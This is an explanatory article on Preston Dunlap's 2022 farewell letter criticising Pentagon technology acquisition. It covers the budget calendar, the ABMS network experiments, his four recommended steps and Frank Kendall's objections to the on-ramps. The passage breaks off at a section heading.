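# Preston Dunlap's 2022 farewell letter on Pentagon bureaucracy ("Ctrl+Alt+Defeat")

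## Dunlap's job and the Air Force network programme, 2019 to early 2022

On 18 April 2022 Preston Dunlap, the first chief architect officer of the US Air Force and Space Force, announced his resignation and posted a long open letter on LinkedIn about why the Pentagon takes so long to adopt new technology, including artificial intelligence, and how to speed this up. The letter drew attention partly because it followed other departures. Bloomberg's *Another Pentagon Official Exits, Saying U.S. Is at Risk of Losing Tech* (2022) reported that two other senior technology officials had recently left with similar warnings: Nicolas Chaillan, the Air Force's first chief software officer, and David Spirk, the Pentagon's chief data officer. Dunlap included instructions for whoever followed him and called the letter a "playbook".

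Dunlap wrote for insiders, and much of the letter makes little sense without some idea of how the Pentagon buys things and what his job was.

### How the Pentagon buys technology

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisitions*, a guide that Congress's own research staff wrote for legislators, divides the business into three steps: identify a weapon the military needs, establish a budget for it, acquire it. Spelled out further, and as things stood between 2019 and 2022, the sequence ran roughly like this:

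1. A military service writes down a capability it lacks and wins approval for the requirement. The approval process had the unlovely name of Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System, and according to The Cipher Brief the Pentagon has since proposed scrapping it.
2. The service asks for money. It fits the project into a five-year spending plan, the first year of that plan becomes a budget request, the request normally reaches Congress in February, and Congress votes on it.
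3. A programme office takes charge of the project. Its manager answers to a programme executive officer, who usually has a whole group of related programmes.
4. The office awards a contract to one or more companies.
5. The companies build prototypes, and the military tests them.
6. If the tests go well, the service pays for production and gets the equipment to the troops. This last part is "fielding".

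In practice, programmes overlap these steps and repeat some of them. But the order matters, and the budget determines how fast programmes move. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defence secretary, introduced the budget system in 1961, in part to take control of spending plans away from the services. Its logic has changed little since. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2022), a budget cycle usually starts more than two years before officials can expect to spend the money.

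According to *DOD Planning, Programming, Budgeting, and Execution (PPBE)* (McGarry, 2022), initial planning for the fiscal 2022 budget began in early 2019. Dunlap arrived at the Air Force at that time, and the fiscal year began on 1 October 2021. If an Air Force unit had found a useful commercial program for sorting drone video in March 2019 and requested it as a new item in that budget, the first money would normally have arrived 31 months later, with the contract, testing and installation still to follow. A company that releases a new version every three months would have released ten by then, and the written requirement would still describe the 2019 version.

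A two-year delay matters little for an aircraft carrier, which takes many years to build anyway, and critics of the system say it suits carriers and bombers. The Defense Innovation Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, complained in 2019 that the long lead time made it harder to adopt digital technology. A 2021 Hudson Institute study that McGarry cites put the wait between spotting a need and signing a first contract at up to six years. Defenders of the system point out that the Pentagon can amend a request it has already sent to Congress, or move money between accounts during the year. But moving money typically requires notifying Congress or getting its prior approval, which is a lot of trouble for a modest software purchase.

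The budget calendar also explains most of the "valley of death", which the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, defines as the failure to move promising technologies into the next stage of development. In the sequence above, it lies between a successful test and a production contract. Research money can pay for a prototype, but buying in quantity requires production money, which somebody must request about two years ahead, before anyone knows whether the prototype will work. Without such a request, a company whose prototype succeeded in early 2020 might have had to wait for the fiscal 2023 budget, which began in October 2022. A large contractor can keep its engineers employed on other work during a gap like that. A start-up with a year's cash can't wait that long, and small companies often run out of funding before the contract comes, as Roza (2022)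 explains in *Air Force technology czar compares dealing with Pentagon bureaucracy to fighting gravity*.

### The chief architect officer

Before 2014 Dunlap worked in Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, the Pentagon office that reviews the services' five-year spending plans, and rose to director of program analysis and chief of staff to the office's head. His biography at the Potomac Officers Club, a networking group for defence executives, says that he led a study of long-range strike weapons and "started the B-21 bomber program". WestExec's *Preston Dunlap*, a profile from the consultancy he later advised, adds that he ran the committee process behind $750 billion of investment decisions. Such biographies tend to flatter their subjects, and nobody starts a bomber programme alone, but his posts did put him close to the people who decided what went into the budget.

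Early in his career, Dunlap joined a start-up that he described to Technology Magazine as "five people in a townhouse". He also worked at a small software firm. In 2014 he moved to the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, a large research centre that does much of its work for the military, and ran national security programmes there.

The Air Force hired Dunlap from the laboratory in March 2019. Defense Daily reported on 8 March that he had started that week in a newly created post in the service's acquisition directorate. According to the official statement, the chief architect was responsible for "families of systems", meaning aircraft, satellites, radios and weapons that separate offices buy but that have to work together in a fight. He was to define the interfaces and standards that would let them exchange data, and to manage the "trade space" and "design margins" across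 the whole family. This means deciding where one system can do less because another does more, and how much room to leave in a design for later additions.

Dunlap's job was loosely defined from the start. In May 2019 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, noted that the chief architect's role in the Air Force's main networking project was "still to be determined". A year later GAO's *Defense Acquisitions* (2020) reported that the October 2018 memorandum creating the post left programme executive officers and their managers with all the authority over their own programmes. Guidance from November 2019 let the chief architect choose and fund new networking projects, which those officers would then carry out. Neither document specified whether he could redirect work that the officers had started with their own money. GAO's example was a data project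 under the executive officer for space programmes. It fitted Dunlap's plans and had received some of the networking money, but no document gave him the power to change its aims or timetable. If he and an executive officer disagreed, the acquisition chief would decide.

Descriptions of Dunlap's job usually mention $70 billion. When he resigned, Inside Defense reported that he had overseen the "architecture" of more than $70 billion in research, development and acquisition. He advised on how the pieces should fit together but did not command the programmes that spent the money. He could steer the networking project more directly. The Air Force requested $302 million for it in fiscal 2021, less than half of one per cent of $70 billion.

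In the Navy, by contrast, the admiral running the equivalent networking effort, Project Overmatch, also headed a command with more than 150 programmes, as Breaking Defense noted in 2022. Dunlap complains in his letter that he arrived to "no budget, no authority". The GAO audit supports his complaint about authority even a year into the job, though he had started to receive some money by then.

### From a radar aircraft to a network

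The networking project was the Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS). When the Air Force started planning it in 2017, the aim was only to replace AWACS, the radar aircraft that track other aircraft. A committee of senior officers approved a requirement along those lines in July 2018. By then the Pentagon had a new defence strategy that assumed fights against Russia or China, and Air Force officials came to think that no single aircraft would be enough. In December 2018 the service cancelled its planned replacement for JSTARS, a surveillance aircraft that tracks vehicles on the ground. In April 2019, a month after Dunlap arrived, Air Force leaders told Congress that ABMS would be a network connecting every sensor to every shooter.

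This was a much bigger undertaking, and according to GAO, the Air Force never formally documented the decision. The only written requirement still dealt mostly with replacing AWACS.

In November 2019 the Air Force made ABMS its contribution to Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2). JADC2 is the Pentagon's plan to let the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force and Marines, and eventually allies, share data and direct operations together on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace.

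Dunlap wanted what he called a "military Internet of Things". Household devices from different makers can share data over a common network without anyone wiring each pair together, and he wanted a satellite, a fighter and an Army gun to do the same. At the time, however, the Air Force typically ran operations from air operations centres, which Dunlap described to C4ISRNET, a trade publication, as buildings where analysts sit at computers with specialised software. Even updating the software could require help from IT staff.

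The plan divided ABMS into 28 development areas. One of them, cloudONE, would store and process data at several levels of secrecy, and another, gatewayONE, would pass messages between platforms that couldn't otherwise communicate. The government would own the underlying open architecture, with published interfaces so that parts from different companies could be added or swapped.

### The on-ramps

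Will Roper, then the Air Force's acquisition chief, backed the idea and Dunlap's unusual way of pursuing it. Dunlap proposed a series of efforts lasting four to six months each instead of one long development contract. Companies, including some that didn't normally sell to the Pentagon, would have to compete more often, and the Air Force could drop whatever failed instead of being tied to one supplier for years.

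The public part of this was a series of field experiments, later known as on-ramps. Every four months, the Air Force would work with one of the combatant commands, the headquarters that would direct forces in a war, on a problem the command faced. Companies would bring existing technology, and troops would use it in an exercise and tell the companies what worked so they could improve it before the next round. Roper, who called the events "connect-a-thons", told Breaking Defense (2019) that the cycle let industry "iterate with testers, acquirers, and warfighters".

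The first one ran from 16 to 18 December 2019, with a live demonstration at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida and a scenario about defending the US homeland. It linked Air Force, Navy and Army equipment, and Roper said it had connected the F-22 and F-35 fighters for the first time. The Air Force also tested a cloud-based application for tracking and managing a battle, which held data classified up to "secret". Host's report, *US Air Force performs first Advanced Battle Management System demonstration*, includes a photograph of the head of Ghost Robotics briefing service members on robot dogs at a technology showcase during the event.

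It is hard to tell from the coverage how much the exercise achieved technically. Defense News' *The Air Force just conducted the first test of its Advanced Battle* noted "sparse detail" about the test and could not establish whether it had used any AI. GAO found that the exercise had moved some data between systems, but not yet through the government-owned equipment that gatewayONE was supposed to provide.

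The Air Force cancelled the April 2020 event because of COVID-19, and Dunlap moved a much larger version to late August or early September. Roper, the programme's chief sponsor, told Breaking Defense (2020) that this event used some 60 types of data feed, sent over 4G and 5G networks and the cloud, and cut the kill chain (the steps from finding a target to hitting it) to "seconds, not minutes".

The on-ramps reversed the usual sequence. The Air Force tested first and planned to work out the requirements from what it learned. It therefore didn't have to write a specification in 2019 for software that would arrive in 2021 or later, but this also left ABMS without firm requirements, a plan for getting the technology ready on time, a cost estimate or an analysis of whether the service could afford it. Officials told GAO that they couldn't estimate the cost of a system whose parts they hadn't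 chosen yet. GAO accepted that this was difficult but still wanted a frequently updated estimate, and the Air Force agreed to its recommendations.

The second gap came after an on-ramp had shown that a product worked. It was a programme office's job to buy the product in quantity, maintain it and upgrade it, but an interim team had been doing that work.

### The transfer of November 2020

On 24 November 2020 Roper signed a memorandum that transferred management of ABMS to the Air Force's Rapid Capabilities Office, a secretive organisation with a record of developing advanced aircraft quickly, including the B-21. The National Academies' *Advanced Battle Management System* (2022), a study by a committee of outside experts, describes how the work was divided. The Rapid Capabilities Office would write the acquisition strategy, draft the overall architecture and deliver the equipment. Dunlap would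 approve that architecture, turn the results of the on-ramps into technical requirements, and chair the board that reviewed the design between events. The acquisition chief kept final authority over all these decisions.

The committee supported the change, and Dunlap did too, at least publicly. In December he told reporters that a proper programme executive office would allow "massive scale", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Dunlap Looks to the Future of ABMS*. He hoped to start releasing usable pieces in February 2021, beginning with a network for troops overseas who had no wired internet connection. Breaking Defense later suggested that his role in ABMS had become "increasingly constrained". The memorandum gives some support to that reading. He kept a say over the design, but another office now handled the contracts and deliveries, and the experiments were the most visible thing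 he still ran.

Dunlap had signed on for two years and agreed to stay for a third. During that third year a new Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, ended the on-ramps.

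## What the letter says is wrong and what it recommends

Dunlap's letter is partly a defence of the experiments that Kendall had stopped. Bloomberg's *Another Pentagon Official Exits* (2022) gives the length of the LinkedIn post as nine pages, while Roza and several other reporters give eight. Bloomberg seems to have had the text before Dunlap posted it, so the difference may come from an earlier version or just a different layout. "Defying gravity" appears in the post's web address and was probably its title. That week's news reports quote different passages, which together cover his diagnosis, his four steps and his closing lines, but less of the reasoning in between.

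### Why new ideas fall back

Dunlap writes that any large organisation contains forces that slow it down. The Washington Examiner's *Pentagon official resigns, issues warning about US losing technological battle* (2022) quotes his list, which includes tradition, budgeting, fear of risk, endless analysis, stovepipes and the "frozen middle". Stovepipes are offices that report up their own chain of command and share little with other offices. The "frozen middle" is management slang for middle managers who neither start changes nor pass on the ones their bosses want. Dunlap compares making changes to defying gravity, because these forces "pull everyone and every idea down to the status quo".

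On this picture, an idea fails unless somebody keeps pushing it, even if nobody opposes it. Elsewhere Dunlap describes something more hostile. Survival Magazine's *Another Top Pentagon Official Resigns* (2022), which reposts a report by American Military News, quotes him on a "beast of bureaucracy" that is "energized to reject the potential of innovation at every turn". It matters which description is right, because a determined official with a little money can make a lot of progress against inertia, as Dunlap believes he did, but needs power over people who actively resist, and Dunlap had very little.

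His list also runs together complaints about process, culture and incentives, which would need different remedies.

Dunlap's most concrete complaints are about process. He writes that what the government produces is "too often obsolete" by the time it arrives, and he blames an acquisition horizon of ten years or more, overly detailed requirements, and hundreds of separate contracts that waste time and money. He calls the result an acquisition "blue screen of death", after the screen Windows shows when it crashes, and says the Pentagon has to repair the hard drive because a reboot won't be enough. Presumably he means that new leaders or another push for innovation would leave the underlying fault in place. The budget calendar partly supports his complaint, though ten years is more accurate for aircraft than for software.

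Dunlap's criticism of Pentagon culture rests mostly on anecdotes. He started with no budget, authority, staff, computers, networks or shared vision, and found "a leaky ceiling, even a broken curtain". While writing the letter, he got a notice that the phone lines at the Pentagon's IT help desk were down. "It's 2022, folks," he added. Other employees had similar complaints. An open letter in January 2022 had asked the department to "fix our computers", and ClearanceJobs, a site for people with security clearances, reported that some staff couldn't open a spreadsheet without freezing their machines. These stories are better evidence of poor maintenance than of resistance to new technology, and a reader could reasonably conclude that the Pentagon should fix its basic IT before buying algorithms.

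An older example supports Dunlap's complaint about culture. Roza recalls that the F-16 fighter began in the late 1960s as the private project of a group led by Colonel John Boyd, who kept it secret for fear that Air Force leaders would kill it. The F-16 became a mainstay of the fleet. Insiders had thus succeeded despite the culture, but only by working in secret, and Dunlap was still describing the same problem half a century later.

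Incentives get the least attention in the published quotations. "No business would ever survive this way," Dunlap writes of the late deliveries. This is a fair point, since a company that sells obsolete products loses its customers, while a military service can expect another budget next year. He also objects to offices that guard their turf, but in these passages he doesn't address the position of the individual official. A manager who buys from an unknown start-up may have to explain a failure to auditors or to Congress, but seldom has to explain buying nothing new. The week before Dunlap resigned, Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks had voiced concern about "real resistance" from Congress to risky approaches that might fail, according to Bloomberg. If much of the caution comes from that resistance, a bolder culture inside the Pentagon will have a limited effect.

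### Step one: shock the system

According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Outgoing 1st Chief Architect Officer Offers 4 Steps*, Dunlap presents his four steps both as advice to his successor and as an account of what he had done. His evidence for them therefore comes almost entirely from his own record.

"Shock the system" means bringing the "mentality and capability" of Silicon Valley into the Pentagon, with Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX as the model. Roza notes that Dunlap gives few specifics on how to do this. The ABMS experiments are probably the best guide to what he had in mind, because people can dismiss a proposal more easily than a working demonstration.

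The SpaceX comparison works in part, because a government office could copy the company's frequent tests and its willingness to let early ones fail. But SpaceX designs, builds and launches its own rockets, and its managers can move money from a failing design to a better one without asking a legislature. The Pentagon buys most of its equipment from other companies, with money that Congress has voted for particular purposes. Dunlap could copy the testing without gaining the control over money that makes quick testing worthwhile.

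He credits the commercial approach with a number of "firsts" for the Defense Department in under two years. Those that the reports mention include:

- shooting down a cruise missile with a hypervelocity projectile fired from the ground, using 5G networks and AI
- getting the datalinks of the F-22 and F-35 fighters to exchange data
- an autonomous algorithm for tasking sensors in space, in the air and on the ground
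- bringing AI into military kill chains
- sharing data and communications across different satellites and aircraft
- "zero trust" security, in which a network keeps checking users and devices even after they have logged in
- DevSecOps, the practice of building security into software while programmers write it

Breaking Defense's *Advanced Battle Management Systems Demo* (2022) adds the Air Force's first use of SpaceX's Starlink satellites, during the ABMS experiments.

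The missile interception is the most striking of these. A hypervelocity projectile is a guided shell that flies at several times the speed of sound. A gun that could reliably stop cruise missiles with such shells would be valuable, because they cost far less than the interceptor missiles usually used. Roza, who reports the claim, gives no date, range or number of shots. As Dunlap describes it, the event showed that sensors, a network and a gun could work together well enough to hit a cruise missile. An air defence unit would also want to know how often the gun misses and how well it works against several missiles at once. In the passage Roza reports, Dunlap doesn't claim that any unit had received the weapon.

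The F-22 and F-35 are both American stealth fighters, but their datalinks, the radio systems they use to exchange data, were incompatible. Dunlap calls this an "embarrassing interoperability black eye". Roper had already announced a first connection between the two at the December 2019 exercise. Roza links Dunlap's claim to an article in The War Zone, a defence news site, whose headline credits a U-2 spy plane acting as a "flying translator". That is a real technical achievement, but it is generous to call it a fix, because the fighters still can't exchange data when the translating aircraft is elsewhere, and a demonstration with one U-2 doesn't equip the fleet.

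Others also deserve credit for some of the items on Dunlap's list. ClearanceJobs attributes the Pentagon-wide DevSecOps initiative to Nicolas Chaillan, the software chief who had resigned seven months earlier, and Dunlap himself writes of what "my team and I" proved.

### What Dunlap says about AI

Three of the claimed firsts involve artificial intelligence: its use in kill chains generally, its part in the missile interception, and the sensor-tasking algorithm.

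The sensor algorithm is the clearest example. A satellite or surveillance aircraft can watch only so much at a time, so somebody has to decide where to point its sensors. Staff officers can do this by sorting through requests, but that takes time, and a target may move before a camera turns towards it. An algorithm that assigns the sensors automatically could cut that delay. It would influence what commanders see, and therefore what they consider attacking, though it wouldn't choose what to attack.

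"AI in kill chains" is much vaguer. The phrase could cover software that filters radar signals or software that recommends a strike, which are very different jobs. The reports don't specify which tasks the AI performed, or whether a person had to approve its output. Dunlap also mentions AI alongside 5G in the missile test, without explaining what either contributed.

None of the reports quotes Dunlap on the risks of military AI, such as misidentified targets or operators who trust a recommendation too readily. The letter may still discuss them, since reporters covering a resignation had little reason to quote such a passage. In the lines they quote, Dunlap treats AI as one of several useful technologies that the Pentagon is too slow to adopt. His general advice to test early and accept failures suits AI well as long as the failures happen in exercises. It gives little guidance on how reliable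 a targeting algorithm should be before troops depend on it, a question that faster fielding makes more urgent.

### Step two: flip the acquisition script

The second step is to change how the Pentagon buys. Dunlap wants it to use commercial technology where that exists, pay for "outcomes, not widgets", replace hundreds of isolated contracts with a better contracting system, draw on private and venture capital, and have combatant commanders run large experiments.

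The case for first trying to buy commercial technology rests on a distinction Dunlap makes in passing. Some of the technology he delivered was "previously unimaginable", he writes, and some was "available commercially, yet beyond DOD's grasp". The government only has to buy the second kind, so a long development programme wastes years. This kind includes a good deal of software, cloud computing and satellite internet. The argument doesn't apply to stealth bombers, which have no private customers.

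Paying for outcomes means specifying a result and leaving the method to the supplier. A traditional requirement for a battlefield radio might fix its weight, frequencies and battery. An outcome might be that a pilot receives a target's location within ten seconds, whether by radio, satellite or something the Air Force hasn't thought of. A company with a better idea can then offer it without asking anyone to rewrite the specification. But somebody still has to define the outcome precisely and measure it, and Dunlap's own programme, ABMS, struggled with this. Breaking Defense recalled that Kendall had complained in September 2021 that ABMS was not focused enough on "specific, measurable improvements". So both men wanted outcomes, but they disagreed about whether the on-ramps were producing any.

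Bloomberg, drawing on the letter and an interview, reports that Dunlap wanted the Pentagon to hire several companies at a time on far more flexible contracts. He was reacting to a defence industry that had shrunk from dozens of large companies in the Cold War to a handful. If three companies are working on the same problem, the Air Force can drop the weakest without starting again, and the other two have a reason to keep improving. But it also pays for some duplicate work, which an auditor may well call waste.

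Private capital could in principle help companies avoid waiting on the budget calendar, because investors can fund a product while the government is still arranging to buy it. They will do that only if they expect the sale to happen. Venture capital can support a company for an extra year or two, but the company still needs a production contract.

Dunlap's last proposed change concerns the combatant commands, which fight wars with equipment that the services choose and buy. Large experiments would let the commands see what is available and press the services for it. His forecast of what would happen if the whole department adopted this approach is "watch and be amazed." He had already tried much of it in the on-ramp experiments. Commands and companies took part, but the experiments did not establish whether the services would then buy anything in quantity.

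### Step three: just deliver already

Dunlap tells officials to break the habit of planning ten years ahead and to get people something usable soon. His main example is from the COVID-19 pandemic, when US Northern Command, the headquarters responsible for defending North America, needed to know where infections were rising. According to Roza, the old method of sharing information by phone and PowerPoint was too slow. In fewer than 60 days, Dunlap's team got the command using software delivered over the network that combined infection data from companies and government agencies and tracked where new hotspots might appear.

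Dunlap calls the result "perhaps the most comprehensive data environment in the country at the time" and writes that it kept American forces safe. He is judging his own product, and neither claim would be easy to test. Showing that it prevented infections would require comparing units that had the data with units that didn't. The 60 days are more persuasive, because a request made in spring 2020 through the ordinary budget process would not have brought in any money until long after the emergency had peaked.

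The pandemic project also had several advantages. It was software, much of the data already existed, the users were desperate, and a mistake in a map of infections does less damage than a mistake in a missile. Everybody from the commander down wanted it to work, so the frozen middle had little chance to block it. Dunlap's other quick deliveries were similar. Breaking Defense mentions products that let Pentagon employees work from home during the pandemic, and Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions a network that let small teams of airmen use their work laptops in remote places. These were useful, and many airmen probably valued a working laptop more than a cruise missile demonstration. They support the claim that the Pentagon can deliver information technology in weeks or months when it really wants to. Weapons also need safety tests, factories and trained crews, and the pandemic example doesn't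 show how to speed those up.

### Step four: slay the valley of death and scale

Dunlap writes that he and his small team had proved with quick successes that change was possible, but "we need this kind of progress at scale".

Dunlap's remedy is mainly technical. When he arrived, he says, the Air Force had no architecture or technical plan for how its platforms should work together. He "found that absence scary", because the service might discover only in combat which platforms couldn't work together. He argues for open architectures, like the one planned for ABMS, across the whole military. He expects this to bring "scale and efficiency", since every service could then buy a new technology that would otherwise go to a single branch or weapons programme.

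Suppose a small company writes a program that picks out vehicles in radar images. If each aircraft has its own private interface, the company has to strike a deal with each manufacturer and adapt the program for each aircraft, and it may run out of money after the first or second. If the aircraft share one published interface, the company can adapt the program once and offer it to every programme office whose aircraft carry a suitable radar. That gives it a bigger market and a lower cost per sale, and gives investors more reason to wait for a return.

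Open architecture does much less about the budget calendar. A program that plugs into five aircraft still needs five offices with money to buy it, and if none of them requested that money two years earlier, the company is still stuck waiting for funding. A common interface makes the wait more worthwhile but no shorter. To close the gap between a successful test and a purchase, officials would need money they can commit as soon as the test succeeds. Dunlap names budgeting among the forces that hold ideas down, but the remedies the press quoted from this step concern design.

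As examples, he cites the B-21 bomber and Next-Generation Air Dominance, the programme to develop the Air Force's next fighter. The open approach makes sense for both. An aircraft may fly for decades, but its computers will age much faster, and the Air Force will want to replace them without returning to the original manufacturer for every change. However, neither aircraft was in service in April 2022, so nobody yet knew whether upgrades would be quick or cheap. Dunlap also wasn't a neutral judge of the fighter programme, which his biography at the Potomac Officers Club lists among his key initiatives. Both programmes are large and well funded, which makes them odd examples for a step about small companies running out of cash.

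Dunlap worries most about losing those companies altogether. He writes that if the Pentagon "loses the heart of America's booming innovation base", the strategic consequences will be among the most devastating in a long time.

### The closing list

Dunlap wanted the Pentagon's underlying system repaired, but he ends his letter with a surprising amount about attitude. His final list, printed by both Air & Space Forces Magazine and ClearanceJobs, has eight habits to avoid, each paired with what his colleagues should do instead. Only a couple of the pairs, those about metrics and purchases, involve anything a new regulation could change directly.

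Dunlap warns his colleagues against complacency and urges them to work as hard as they can. He wants them to look for better methods instead of repeating old ones, and not to let process distract them from delivering a product. He says they should compete with China rather than each other, and put defending the country ahead of protecting their own turf. They should also pay more attention to what the system produces than to what goes into it, and invest in what they need instead of buying the same things. He asks them not to get comfortable with the status quo while there is a better way to fight for.

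## How officials and the press responded in 2022

The Air Force responded calmly to the letter. Its spokesperson, Ann Stefanek, told Bloomberg that Dunlap had "worked tirelessly" for three years and that the military was grateful for his service. Bloomberg did not quote her responding to any of his criticisms.

Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official who had often written and spoken about China's military, gave the warmest praise. She called Dunlap's departure "a loss" and said he had brought more than 100 new commercial contractors to the Air Force. But she added that the Pentagon struggled to do this at scale, saying "It's way too hard." Her figure is the best anyone offered for Dunlap's record, though it only counts companies coming in. Dunlap wanted officials to judge by outputs, and by that standard the number of those companies that went on to win production contracts matters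 more. Flournoy didn't give that number. She also co-founded WestExec, the consultancy that later took Dunlap on as a senior adviser. WestExec's profile of him is undated, so we can't tell from it whether the two had discussed the role when she praised him.

In his Bloomberg interview, Dunlap said the Pentagon lagged behind American companies in data, distributed computing, software, AI and cybersecurity. He then said the country risked losing its edge over potential adversaries. That doesn't follow directly, since the Pentagon could be years behind Silicon Valley and still ahead of the Chinese military.

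Dunlap supplied part of the missing argument on television the next day. According to Fox News' *Tech concerns lead to resignation of top Pentagon official*, he said that anyone with resources could get AI technology, and that rivals could also use American companies' work because the United States is an open society. If everybody can get the same AI, the advantage goes to whichever military adopts it first. This is plausible, but Fox quotes no evidence from him on how quickly China's forces adopt new technology. He also cited Russia's invasion of Ukraine, then nearly eight weeks old, as a warning against complacency.

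Some serving officials agreed with Dunlap that the Pentagon adopted technology too slowly. Michael Brown, who ran the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for working with technology companies, called slow adoption a "glaring weakness" before a Senate committee that month.

### Kendall's case against the on-ramps

Frank Kendall, the Air Force secretary, had run acquisition for the whole Pentagon under President Obama, and he had made up his mind about Dunlap's experiments long before the letter. C4ISRNET's *New US Air Force secretary to shake up Advanced Battle Management Program* reports that in an August 2021 interview, weeks after taking office, Kendall said he wanted "real capability in the hands of operators" and not just a demonstration of some "cool thing". He was open to different measures of that capability, such as enemy losses against the Air Force's own or the number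 of targets it dealt with in a given time, as long as the Air Force could show a return on the money.

Kendall was blunter in a speech on 20 September. Pope's official account, *Kendall presents unsparing blueprint for confronting China, other threats*, quotes him dismissing "unmaintainable token prototypes" left behind after an experiment. A prototype that a company leaves with a squadron may have no spare parts, no manual and nobody whose job is to fix it, so the squadron can't rely on it in a war. Kendall wanted further experiments only if they improved operations and reduced the risk of a later acquisition programme.

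The ABMS on-ramps stopped. Lieutenant General Clinton Hinote, who handled strategy and requirements, told reporters that Kendall had asked hard questions about ABMS and that "in some cases our answers weren't that good", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force ABMS Refocus* (2021). The questions were fairly basic: where targeting data would originate, where it would go, what kind of radio signal would carry it, and where somebody would combine it and make a decision. In March 2022 Kendall was still insisting on "clear operational benefit", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Kendall details 'Seven Operational Imperatives' & how they forge the Future Force*.

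Congress had done much to end the experiments before Kendall, who gets most of the credit or blame, took office in July 2021. It gave ABMS $158.5 million for fiscal 2021 instead of the $302 million requested, citing "unjustified growth". According to the Congressional Research Service's *Advanced Battle Management System (ABMS)* (2022), the Air Force then curtailed an on-ramp in Europe in February 2021 and cancelled another in the Pacific that spring, both for lack of money. In June, General David Allvin, the Air Force's vice chief of staff, conceded that the service perhaps hadn't shown Congress "a clear enough path" to justify the request.

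### Did the bureaucracy stop good work?

Dunlap's account implies that ABMS produced useful things that the system then blocked, while Kendall's implies that it produced demonstrations that nobody had arranged to turn into equipment. There is evidence for both, though more for Kendall's.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) faulted the planning of ABMS in an April 2020 audit, and its examples support Kendall. The Air Force's description of cloudONE, the data storage project, didn't specify how much data it had to hold, how many people would use it or how fast it had to work. Officials told GAO that the first contracts were meant to show that the new approach was feasible, not to develop particular capabilities for ABMS. That is a reasonable way to spend a few million dollars at the start, but it meant that a successful test didn't bring the Air Force much closer to buying anything.

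GAO named three similar past attempts to link forces through new networks, radios or satellites. The Pentagon cancelled two and cut back the third, in each case partly because the technology wasn't ready in time. Dunlap's old office, Cost Assessment and Program Evaluation, thought ABMS was bigger than any of the three and called it high-risk. The Air Force replied that it would avoid these failures by using only mature technology, but GAO pointed out that the Air Force hadn't yet identified which technologies it needed.

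General David Goldfein, then the Air Force's chief of staff, objected that GAO's analysis left out classified information. GAO answered that it had seen the classified material and that this didn't change its findings.

Later evidence is more favorable to Dunlap's method. GAO has closed all four of its recommendations as implemented. Air Force officials said in August 2025 that they keep development affordable by funding only short rounds that fit within each year's budget, and that they switch to something else if users want it more. Dunlap had argued for much the same approach in 2020. By 2025, though, the Air Force was also producing the cost estimates and technology assessments it had lacked when he ran the experiments.

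At least one on-ramp led towards a purchase. In September 2020 the Air Force used a KC-46 tanker to relay data from older fighters to newer ones such as the F-22. In May 2021 it chose a communications pod for the KC-46 as the first ABMS product. The pod was also supposed to let the F-22 and F-35 exchange data. Eight months from a field experiment to a decision is very quick by Pentagon standards, but four months after the decision, Hinote said the Air Force still hadn't decided which radios to use.

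Dunlap's better example comes from Kendall. In the same September 2021 speech in which he criticised ABMS, Kendall said that the chief architect's office had that year put AI into "a live operational kill chain" for the first time. He called it a move from experimentation to "real military capability". An Air Force spokesperson told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the algorithms recognised possible targets automatically and ran in the Distributed Common Ground System, a network of sites where analysts study surveillance data. They helped analysts do a slow job faster, and any of the sites could use them. This is a narrower use than the phrase "AI in kill chains" suggests, and neither Kendall nor the spokesperson gave an error rate. But by Kendall's account, Dunlap's office had delivered something that people were using in real operations.

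The National Academies provided the most independent assessment. Its study was on the reading list of the Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E (2022), by 3 May, about two weeks after the letter. The committee thought ABMS was "on track" for an unconventional programme but unfinished. It found that most of the performance evidence came from on-ramps, where a network doesn't face all the physical limits of real operations, and it backed Kendall's call for metrics. It also recommended setting specific requirements for keeping communications and data working when an enemy interferes with them. Dunlap had counted early work on communications that might prove "impervious to attack" among his successes, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2022), but the committee's recommendation suggests that more work was needed.

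None of these sources identifies a finished ABMS product that troops wanted and officials refused to buy, which is a serious gap in Dunlap's case. But his demonstrations lacked a route to production partly because he had no power to create one. Brigadier General Luke Cropsey, who later ran the programme, recalled in AFA's *Warfighters in Action Brig. Gen. Cropsey Full Transcript* (2023) that the Air Force had brought in the Rapid Capabilities Office to add "acquisition rigor" to the results. The Air Force did this almost a year after the first experiment, but could have done it at the start.

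### What Kendall wanted instead

On 19 April, the day after Dunlap resigned, Kendall spoke at the National Press Club in Washington. He praised Dunlap's performance and said he planned to meet him before he left. Asked whether he would appoint a successor, he said, "I'm looking at that." He said organisations managed individual programmes, but nobody was "in charge of the overall design" of things that had to work together. Breaking Defense reports that he wanted to create a position with more of that responsibility and hadn't decided what to call it. He mentioned the Navy's Project Overmatch as a possible model.

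The Air Force had hired Dunlap as its chief architect three years earlier to make separate systems work together. Its secretary was now saying that nobody was in charge of this, which comes close to conceding Dunlap's complaint that he had arrived with "no authority".

Kendall sounded like Dunlap on other points too. He said to the same audience that someone had recently told him a programme needed a 21-month study. Pope quotes his answer in *Kendall says budget request meets current needs*: "We cannot move at the speed of bureaucracy." Both men thought that China made speed urgent, and both wanted to give companies a problem and let them propose solutions. In his August 2021 interview, Kendall had suggested that future demonstrations should present an operation the Air Force wanted to carry out and let companies compete to improve it, an idea very close to Dunlap's "outcomes, not widgets".

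Dunlap and Kendall disagreed more about the valley of death. Dunlap's remedy was mostly open architecture, with more commercial technology and private capital. In July, at the Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat on Modernization and the Future of Warfare* (2022), Kendall said the Pentagon already had access to plenty of technology. He said it had responded to the valley of death largely by setting up more organisations to scout for ideas and build prototypes, when what it lacked was the priorities and money to move prototypes into production. He proposed asking of each prototype whether the Air Force would buy it even if it worked, and said that if the answer was no, "we should stop."

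Kendall is probably right that money is the main obstacle, but officials can only say in advance that they will buy something, as his test requires, if they already know what it is for. Dunlap ran open-ended experiments partly to find uses that nobody had written down. Applying Kendall's test strictly would save money on gadgets, but it would also prevent some of those discoveries.

### Other complaints from inside

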